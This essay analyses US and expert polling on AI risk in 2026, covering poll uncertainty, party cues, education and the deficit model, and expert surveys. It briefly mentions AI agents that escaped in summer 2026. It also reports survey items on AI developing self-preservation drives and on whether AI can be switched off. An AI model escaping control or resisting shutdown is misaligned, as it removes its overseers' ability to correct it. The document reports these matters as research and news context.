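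From September 17 to 20, Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online for Reuters, and 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Thirty-nine percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. Only 11% thought its impact was positive.

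A three-point rise is too small to establish that opinion changed. The poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, its margin was similar, and the margin for the difference between the two polls is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The true change could plausibly be anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. A gap of three points or more would appear about one time in six even if nobody had changed their mind. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real three-point rise, the pollsters would need about 4,100 people in each poll.

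The record high adds little evidence of an increase. If Reuters and Ipsos asked the question every month, September's reading was the seventh, and the latest of seven readings will be the highest one time in seven by chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reported a rise in the same week, so some increase is more likely than the Reuters figures alone suggest. It may have been small, since a rise from 36% to 39% is equivalent to less than 0.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for the 400-word article on risks.

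### Why polls can't identify the cause

Opinion of AI was already getting worse before the summer. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. In Quinnipiac's September poll, after the escapes, the resignation and the calls to slow down, the figure was 53%. On this question, then, the increase came before the events that were supposed to explain it. (A question about daily life may not pick up a new fear of losing control of AI, of course.)

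Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI had become more negative after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported rising concern in the same age group in August, before Coxon resigned. Fear of job losses is an obvious alternative explanation. In June, after a wave of job cuts that companies linked to AI, 53% of Americans feared that someone in their household could lose their job to it (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026).

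The fear of losing control also predated the escaped agents. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), a poll from August 2025, 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control. Someone who already believed this may have taken the escape as confirmation, but they would give a pollster the same answer even if they now held the belief more firmly.

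Results from different pollsters can't fill the gaps, just as YouGov's and Quinnipiac's figures on human survival can't be read as a trend. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported a figure of 64% from the Associated Press and NORC. Treating these two results as a trend would suggest that the escapes of AI agents that summer had made people less worried.

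Reuters found that 39% of people were negative about AI's impact, but half said they weren't sure or didn't answer. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that a majority were negative. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer if they can, as 37% did in a recent Pew Research Center survey. The only result that held in all five was that more people were negative than positive.

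Even a large, clear rise in one pollster's series wouldn't show which event caused it. The resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the calls for a slowdown all fell between the August and September polls, when politicians were also campaigning for the midterm elections and communities were arguing over data centres. Asking people whether they followed the news doesn't solve this, because those already worried about AI probably followed it more closely.

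A survey already under way when news breaks offers a better test. Researchers can compare people interviewed in the two days before an announcement with those interviewed in the two days after. If the order of the interviews was more or less random, the groups should differ only in what they had heard. Researchers could also show a report on the escaped agents to a random half of a sample, but by late September many participants in both halves would already have known about them. Such an experiment works best on the day the news comes out, before most people have heard it.

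## Political identity

The calls to slow AI development in September 2026 soon became political. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaigns. Politics could shape perceived AI risk because people judge dangers in a way that protects their group's values, or because they copy their party's position. Either explanation has to account for a change in the United States, where the party that was more worried in 2023 was no longer the more worried one in 2026.

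### Values and cues

Cultural cognition is the theory that people judge risks in ways that protect their group's view of how society should work. The American legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues place people on two scales, one from individualism to communitarianism and the other from accepting hierarchy to wanting equality. Someone who prizes free enterprise has a motive to doubt that a factory is poisoning a river, because admitting it would justify restrictions on factories and might annoy their friends. The theory therefore predicts that individualists will play down the dangers of AI. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, cites some support for this prediction, reporting that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found more positive attitudes towards AI among individualists.

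A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about which position its supporters should take. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to immigration, traces the idea to the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people take their political views from politicians and the media instead of working through complicated issues themselves. Cues tend to be more effective when an issue is complex or people know little about politics.

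The two theories make different predictions about an issue on which the parties have no settled position. If cultural cognition is right, people with different values should disagree about AI even while politicians ignore it, provided they can see which answer suits their side. If people copy their parties, supporters of different parties should not diverge until their leaders take positions. They should then diverge quickly, and switch sides if the leaders do. The theories are hard to tell apart in practice because leaders usually choose positions that suit their supporters' values.

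Neither the left nor the right has an obvious position on AI. A conservative may admire AI companies as businesses but resent what their chatbots do to children. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff cite research in which Democrats were more willing to support controversial police uses of AI, such as predicting crime, although they trust the police less.

Jacobson and her colleagues studied American state legislatures before the parties had taken positions on AI. They surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Support for these laws often crossed party lines. The researchers argue that AI becomes partisan when politicians:

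- define the problem in terms that one party already uses, such as racial bias in policing;
- propose a remedy the parties already fight over, such as a new tax;
- bring in campaigners or companies that one side distrusts; or
- put AI into a policy area where the parties are already opposed.

Sponsors who wanted votes from both parties could avoid some of this by calling academics as witnesses and attaching AI to a less contentious subject. The study probably makes cooperation look easier than it was, because the researchers examined only laws that had passed. Also, only about 2% of the legislators they invited answered the survey.

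### How the American gap changed

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in Pew Research Center's 2021 and 2023 surveys, but by June 2025 the two parties were about equally worried (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The share of Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, this share fell by nine points after 2023, to 50%. Tech Brew (2025) puts the gap between the parties at about 15 points in both earlier surveys.

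The change of president in January 2025 might explain why Republicans became less worried. It can't explain most of the Democrats' increase, since 15 of the 20 points came by 2023, while a Democrat was president. Republican worry must have risen by a similar amount over the same two years, because the gap between the parties stayed about the same. Something that affected both parties, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, better explains the rise up to 2023.

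Party matters much more when people judge who should be in charge of AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. By February 2026, the figures had reversed to 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). This reversal seems more likely to reflect the change in control of the White House than a change in either party's basic values within two years.

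Opinions of the companies also split by party. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Two years later, the figures were 53% and 65%. Axios reported that in the May 2026 Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point higher in 2024.

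Anthropic's party gap was only 1 point. The company had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to remove safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The difference suggests Republicans were partly judging which companies were on their side, since a general warming to AI should have helped Anthropic too. Party gaps also widened for TikTok, Meta and X, so some of the change may have little to do with AI.

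A party's supporters can lose trust in AI companies without coming to see AI as more dangerous. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, similar shares of Democrats (48.7%), independents (49.5%) and Republicans (47.0%) chose one of the top two answers for risk to society. However, Eom and colleagues found that 54% of Democrats supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 45% of Republicans. The gap on industry funding was only 4 points. The parties have argued about federal spending for decades, and that disagreement apparently influenced people's answers about AI.

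Several polls in 2026 found Democrats more worried about AI, but by very different margins. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) measured general views of AI in February and March, and YouGov asked about the pace of AI in late May and early June. The Associated Press and NORC asked a similar question in a poll covered by Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published in October.

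| What people said | When | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| AI is risky for society (top two answers) | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues |
| Negative view of AI | February–March 2026 | 45% | 38% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
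| AI will harm their career opportunities and wages | May 2026 | 40% | 32% | Axios |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | Reported October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | Fortune |

Only the first two rows of the table are a trend. The others come from different pollsters asking different questions, so the apparent pattern across the whole table, in which the parties change places and then move apart, may not reflect a real change in opinion. The pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters, while YouGov reports independents separately.

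The gap grew from 5 points to about 25 between the last two rows, mostly because fewer Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. The questions are very similar, but the pollsters and wording differ, so we can't tell how much of the change was real. The change is what we would expect if Trump's supporters were following his lead, since he had opposed a slowdown by the time the second poll appeared.

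Comparing answers within the Associated Press poll avoids that problem. Most people in both parties thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. The same respondents divided sharply over how fast AI should be developed, an issue on which the president had taken a side. This is better evidence for party cues, but different priorities could also explain the split. Republicans were more likely to give high priority to economic growth and competition with countries such as China, and anyone with those priorities has a reason to want AI developed quickly. Some of them may have got those priorities from Trump too, though.

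Neither party seems to have an advantage on AI yet. Few Americans in the poll thought either party was better at handling it, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

### A party gap without politics

Differences between supporters of two parties can come from education, age and work rather than from politics itself. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found a clear case of this in Gallup surveys of 17,369 American workers from 2024 and 2025. Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI at work at least a few times a week, but they were also much more likely to have a college degree (57% compared with 30%).

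Suppose that 35% of graduates and 15% of non-graduates use AI often, regardless of party. Among 100 Democrats, the 57 graduates include about 20 frequent users and the 43 non-graduates include about 6, for a total of 26. Among 100 Republicans, the 30 graduates and the 70 non-graduates each include about 10 or 11, for a total of 21. The five-point gap arises only because more Democrats are graduates.

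When Bloom and Makridis accounted for education, the partisan gap in frequent AI use fell from 4.8 points to 0.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they also accounted for background, occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely to use AI often.

Differences in the parties' demographic makeup could create gaps in worry in the same way, but probably only small ones. Women made up 54% of the Democratic workers and 40% of the Republican ones, and in the Wisconsin survey women were about six points more likely than men to see a high risk to society. If the whole public divides like these workers, gender would make Democrats less than one point more worried. Education can't explain the 25-point gap over the speed of AI either. The share of graduates differed by 27 points, so for education to explain the gap, nearly all graduates and almost nobody else would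 have to think that AI was developing too fast.

Fear of losing one's job to AI used to differ very little by party. In 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. In a later version of their paper, Bloom and Makridis report that the gap had reached 4.2 points by early 2026. They could not explain it by differences in education and jobs, and suggest that Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than their working lives.

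The gap is large, given that only about one worker in eight has this fear. It is also recent, and the researchers found it after a change in the political climate that affected much besides AI. Democrats who are pessimistic about the economy under a Republican president may also be pessimistic about their jobs, whatever they think of the technology.

### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

People who agree about how risky AI is may still disagree about whom it will hurt. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their patterns of answers. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that they found four groups.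 One expected AI to help workers and bring consumers cheaper and better products. Another expected it to harm consumers and make workers' skills unnecessary.

In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein and colleagues report that these beliefs already lined up with party preferences, and conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions. This is hard to reconcile with the Wisconsin survey, where supporters of different parties gave almost the same answers about risk. One possible reason is that a question about workers, companies and consumers resembles the economic questions on which the parties have long disagreed, while a question about "risk for society" doesn't suggest anyone to blame. Borwein and colleagues' survey was also large enough to detect party differences of about 0.1 standard deviations, so the alignment could be real but modest.

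Dolan suggests that voters apply their party's existing ideas about unions, regulation and markets to AI and so agree with the party's leaders. That is plausible, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show it. People who think companies exploit workers may have chosen their party for that reason and reached the same conclusion about AI as its leaders without hearing a politician mention it.

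### Putting a politician's name on it

An experiment could settle some of this by changing who delivers a message while keeping the message the same. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey close to this design. In January 2026, Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal attempts to stop states regulating AI. Each respondent read about a candidate for Congress with a randomly chosen party (Democratic or Republican) and policy (one of three), and said whether this description would make them more or less likely to vote for that person.

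Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters strongly favoured Democratic candidates who wanted the same. Nationally, Trump voters were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit states' regulation of AI, although the president had signed an order to limit it and Republican leaders in Congress had twice tried to pass such a limit. Trump voters in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed these candidates.

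So a president's voters don't automatically adopt his position. But Republicans were hearing conflicting cues, since Senator Josh Hawley, for one, was attacking AI as a threat to working people. The experiment also measured how people say they would vote, which Toscano and Stone advise treating with caution. It didn't directly measure how dangerous people think AI is.

In the same survey, Toscano and Stone showed people statements by Hawley, Pope Leo XIV and several technology leaders without naming the speakers. Among respondents, 44% agreed with Hawley's attack on AI and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing it is a moral obligation. If the researchers had named the speakers to a random half of the sample, they could have measured how much each name raised or lowered agreement among Democrats and Republicans.

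Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political messages without party labels on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. If cues work best on complex subjects that people know little about, they should work especially well on AI. Only 24% of the control group could pick the correct description of how large language models work from three options, less than the third expected from guessing.

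In one experiment, people read an optimistic statement by an invented politician who promised that AI and automation would create jobs, a pessimistic statement about job losses, or a balanced one. A control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation and gave up to two reasons. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, or about 0.14 standard deviations, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People who read the pessimistic statement were also 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, though some were surely repeating what they had just read.

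Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic statement made concern about job losses more common mainly among people who had been optimistic, and that the optimistic statement reduced concern only among those who had been pessimistic. This is the opposite of what cultural cognition would lead us to expect, which is that people resist messages that contradict their outlook. Part of this was unavoidable, because someone who already worries about jobs has little room to worry more. People are also much less attached to optimism about AI than to a political party. Still, they found no significant differences by political ideology, which counts against the idea that left and right were already inclined to respond differently to such messages.

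The optimistic and balanced statements also each made respondents about three points less willing to sign a petition about AI, while the pessimistic one made no clear difference. Battiston and colleagues think these results help to explain why politicians had said so little about AI by then, since a party gains little from an issue that moves voters towards the middle. The effects on policy views were short-lived, as the researchers found no differences between the groups when they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

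An unnamed politician with no stated party can't give a party cue, but researchers have varied the party in experiments on a related subject. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, to test whether partisans discounted bad news about their own side. The same approach would work for warnings about AI. Everyone would read that AI systems might escape human control, and the warning would be attributed to a Republican leader, a Democratic leader or nobody. If Republicans became more worried when a Republican gave the warning and less worried when a Democrat did, the difference would be the effect of the cue.

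### Beyond American parties

Party cues come from particular leaders, so the relationship between party and worry should vary from country to country, but there is little evidence on whether it does. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between the United States, Germany and Italy in how people responded to political arguments about AI, despite the countries' different institutions. This doesn't show that the same kinds of voter are worried in each country.

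*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, and finds that the two groups differ systematically in how they expect AI to affect companies, consumers and workers. This is weak evidence against the idea that people simply take their opinions from politicians, because few voters know what their local councillor thinks about AI, and comparing all politicians with all citizens could miss agreement between a party's leaders and its supporters.

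The same values could also lead to different attitudes to AI in different countries. Surveys have linked these attitudes with education, trust and views of science, but *Conditional Values* (2026) points out that it remains unclear whether these factors form one pro-AI worldview or combine differently in different societies. A person who respects authority might welcome AI where a trusted government promotes it and fear it where the government warns against it. If the effect of values depends on the government in this way, a survey of American individualists would be a poor guide to individualists in other countries.

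## Whether knowing more about AI changes worry

Many AI researchers think people worry about AI largely because they don't understand it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 671 researchers in October 2023 how far people's concerns about future risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". Only 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all".

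What social scientists call the deficit model holds that the public fears a technology because it lacks information, so supplying that information should remove the fear. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that social research has already shown this to be a flawed explanation of mistrust in other technologies. AI could still be an exception, and the model makes a prediction that can be tested: people who know more will worry less. But "knowing more" could mean having a degree, feeling well informed, passing a test, using chatbots every day or doing AI research for a living, and there is no reason to expect all of these to have the same effect.

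### Education

In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, people with more education were no less likely to see AI as a high risk to society. They were more likely to see benefits and much more likely to want research funded.

| | High school or less | Some college | Four-year degree or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky for society (top two answers) | 48.3% | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| AI is beneficial for society (top two answers) | 20.8% | 26.2% | 27.8% |
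| Support federal funding of AI research | 35.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% |
| Support industry funding of AI research | 39.3% | 51.3% | 60.7% |

If each group had about 800 people, chance alone could produce a gap of up to five points between two of them. The survey could therefore have missed a small effect of education on perceived risk, but not a large one.

The table also suggests that people judge risk and benefit at least partly separately. Based on the affect heuristic, we would expect graduates, who saw more benefit, to see less risk, but they seem to have seen no less risk than others.

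A person might want the government to fund AI research because they think AI is dangerous and hope the research will make it safer, so support for funding doesn't necessarily mean less worry. Graduates were also more likely to have an opinion. Their support for federal funding was 19 points higher than that of the least educated, but only about 12 of those points came from fewer people being opposed, and about 8 came from fewer people choosing the neutral answer.

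Some of the difference may have little to do with what people learned at college. Eom and colleagues found that support for federal funding was 41.4% among people with incomes under $35,000 and 58.8% among those with $200,000 or more. The gap was wider between people who gave science little authority (32.0%) and those who gave it a lot (62.2%). *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to the January 2019 report on American attitudes, separates education from income. With other characteristics held equal, support for developing AI was 0.18 standard deviations higher among college graduates than among the least educated group, and 0.16 higher among people with incomes over $100,000 than among the poorest. Both effects are small. A degree is also a poor measure of knowledge about AI, because most graduates studied something else.

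### Feeling informed, being informed and using AI

Researchers who want a more direct measure usually study "AI literacy". *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) quotes a definition that covers evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool. The scholars who proposed this definition list 17 competencies, including identifying AI's strengths and weaknesses. On this view, a literate person should worry more about some things. For example, a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent court cases has a useful worry that a less informed colleague lacks.

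Researchers measure literacy with knowledge tests, with projects, or by asking people to rate themselves, and the results can differ. Most of the people Battiston and colleagues tested didn't know how large language models work. But in the Wisconsin survey, 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 68% rejected the statement that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, which shows they weren't just agreeing with everything. Over half had seen AI give a convincing wrong answer themselves. Many people therefore know about an important defect without knowing what causes it, and explaining the cause might not reassure them.

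Self-ratings seem at first to fit the deficit model better. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), 33% of people who said they could explain AI in detail used generative AI, compared with 13% of those who believed AI was a big risk to society. In Germany, too, people who felt better prepared to deal with AI saw slightly less risk in it.

Using AI might reassure people, as the deficit model predicts, or worried people might avoid it and so never learn to explain it. Having an office job or liking gadgets might make people both more confident and less worried. Enthusiasts may also overrate their own knowledge. Feeling knowledgeable can also make people warier, as it did among financial chatbot users who thought they understood finance.

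People who use AI often worry about it too. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots, and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% agreed with both.

American opinion over time fits the deficit model badly. According to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 40% in August 2024, and the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 51%. Hearing about AI isn't the same as understanding it, and much of what people heard may have been alarming. But if alarming information raised concern, that also counts against the model, in which information calms people regardless of its content. In the experiments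 with warnings and news articles, people who learned about the risks of AI became more negative about it.

Some worries also don't depend on technical facts. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), about half of 5,023 adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. They may be wrong, but they wouldn't learn that from a course on neural networks.

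A fair test would be to give such a course to a random half of a group and compare their worries with the other half's some months later. The test would need to ask about particular uses of AI. The questionnaire in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) would suit this, because it covers concern about 12 named risks, how risky people think each of ten applications is, and how willing they are to adopt each one. If the course worked well, students might become more worried about unreliable applications and less worried about reliable ones. Their average worry might then stay the same, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that they had learned nothing.

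### The same questions for experts and the public

If knowing more about AI reduces worry, the people who know most about it should worry least. Pew's report is the best comparison because Pew asked the public and AI experts identical questions. It surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. The second column of the table below gives the experts' answers. The figures on specific worries and on regulation come from one chapter of the report, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

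| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
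| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| AI will be bad for elections | 50% | 61% |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | about 60% | 56% |

The experts were far more optimistic than the public overall, but they were just as worried about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information and elections. AI researchers can observe these harms in their own systems. The two groups differed most over benefits, such as better work and personal advantage. The experts therefore differ from the public in roughly the way that graduates differ from other people in Wisconsin's data, but by much more.

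Experts were more pessimistic than the public about some jobs. Of the experts, 62% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, so more information might well have strengthened Ron Theusch's fear for his own job. Experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers (38% against 23%).

### Who the experts were

Pew's experts were people who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS (a leading research conference), a summit on AI in finance, and a conference on fairness and accountability. Of those surveyed, 40% were students, 66% worked at a college or university, and 74% were men. Only 12% of the people on Pew's list took part, and Pew did not weight their answers because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts.

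The number of men matters because male and female experts disagreed so much. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of the women. If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, which accounts for only 6 or 7 points of the 39-point gap with the public. The disagreement between male and female experts is also hard to explain with the deficit model, because both groups work on AI and ignorance among the women is an unlikely cause of a 27-point difference.

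Experts' views also seem to vary with where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. People may come to trust the industry that employs them, or those who distrust it may choose to work elsewhere. Three-quarters of AI experts expected to benefit personally from AI, which is reasonable because demand for AI raises demand for their skills. That expectation could make them optimistic even if they knew no more about the technology than other people.

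Self-selection could make AI experts less worried than the public even if learning about AI changed nobody's mind. Suppose half of all 18-year-olds are technology optimists, of whom 10% think AI is likely to cause major harm, and half are pessimists, of whom 60% think so. The overall share is 35%, the same as Pew's figure for the public. Now suppose the optimists are four times as likely to go into AI research, and nobody changes their mind. Among researchers, the share who expect major harm will be (4 × 10% + 1 × 60%) ÷ 5, or 20%, the same as Pew's figure for the experts. The real numbers are unknown, and experience surely changes some minds, but the gap alone can't show that knowledge reduces fear.

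Selection can also work in the other direction. Before the talk, the median answer among Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience was around 50%. They contrast this with a median of 5% among the AI researchers who answered much the same question in Grace and colleagues' survey.

### Thousands of researchers

That survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues gives the fullest picture of the field in 2023. Of these researchers, 68% thought AI that could outperform humans at every task was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median among all researchers was 5%. Other questions about extinction or severe disempowerment produced medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

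These estimates are lower than the public's. In the same year, Rethink Priorities found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction before 2100 was about 15%, although the AI researchers were judging a broader set of disasters. Still, Grace and colleagues found that 58% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Many of those who blame public concern on misunderstanding therefore probably share some of that concern.

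Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may lean towards alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk, and argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could see the future. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That helps, but the check compares people on characteristics the surveyors already know, so it can't easily show whether more worried researchers were more likely to answer.

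In summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey, inviting 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers on a popular preprint site and analysing 4,260 responses. Only 9% of these researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Fewer than 1% saw no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when choosing from a list of harms, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top. The comparison is loose because the researchers worked in 92 countries, though those in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

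Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention that such risks receive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Like the polls about the most likely cause of extinction, the question measures how people rank a risk against others, not how seriously they take it. The result also depends on how finely the answers are divided. Alignment and control made up another 4%, "advanced AI" 2% and disempowerment 1%. Together with existential risk, these come to about 10%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category, compared with 11% for malicious use, the largest single category.

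A third survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, suggests that scientists' optimism comes from seeing more benefit, not less risk. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 41% of the survey's 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Sceptics made up 10% of the scientists and 25% of the public. If sceptics are people who see high risks and few benefits, as the name implies, about half of the scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. On that reading, expertise made almost no difference to perceived risk, just as education made none in Wisconsin.

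The definition of an expert can change the answer completely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction, but these experts were still much more pessimistic than Pew's. People who work on AI risk presumably know more about it than the average conference speaker, but may also have chosen the work because they were worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found the least concern among the experts least familiar with AI safety, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

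Pew's survey and O'Donovan and colleagues' both date from 2024, before the escapes and warnings of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. But if researchers have become more worried, it can't be because they know less about AI than they did three years ago.

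## Why AI experts disagree with one another

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1%. Ignorance of the technology can't explain this gap, since LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Researchers have therefore looked for explanations in what experts expect future AI to be like, how much safety research they know, what they accept as evidence, and whom they work with.

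### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge where Field was doing the study.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed, followed by the average rating in each profession. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

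| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
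| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that it would have no goals of its own, that its operators could switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. Many experts must have held a mixture of these views. At least 20%, for instance, agreed both that the risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about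 them.

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives in an advanced AI (a gap of 0.4 points), but they were far more doubtful that people could switch it off (a gap of 1.6 points). The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. Even with so few people, chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger gap, but it could explain the smaller one.

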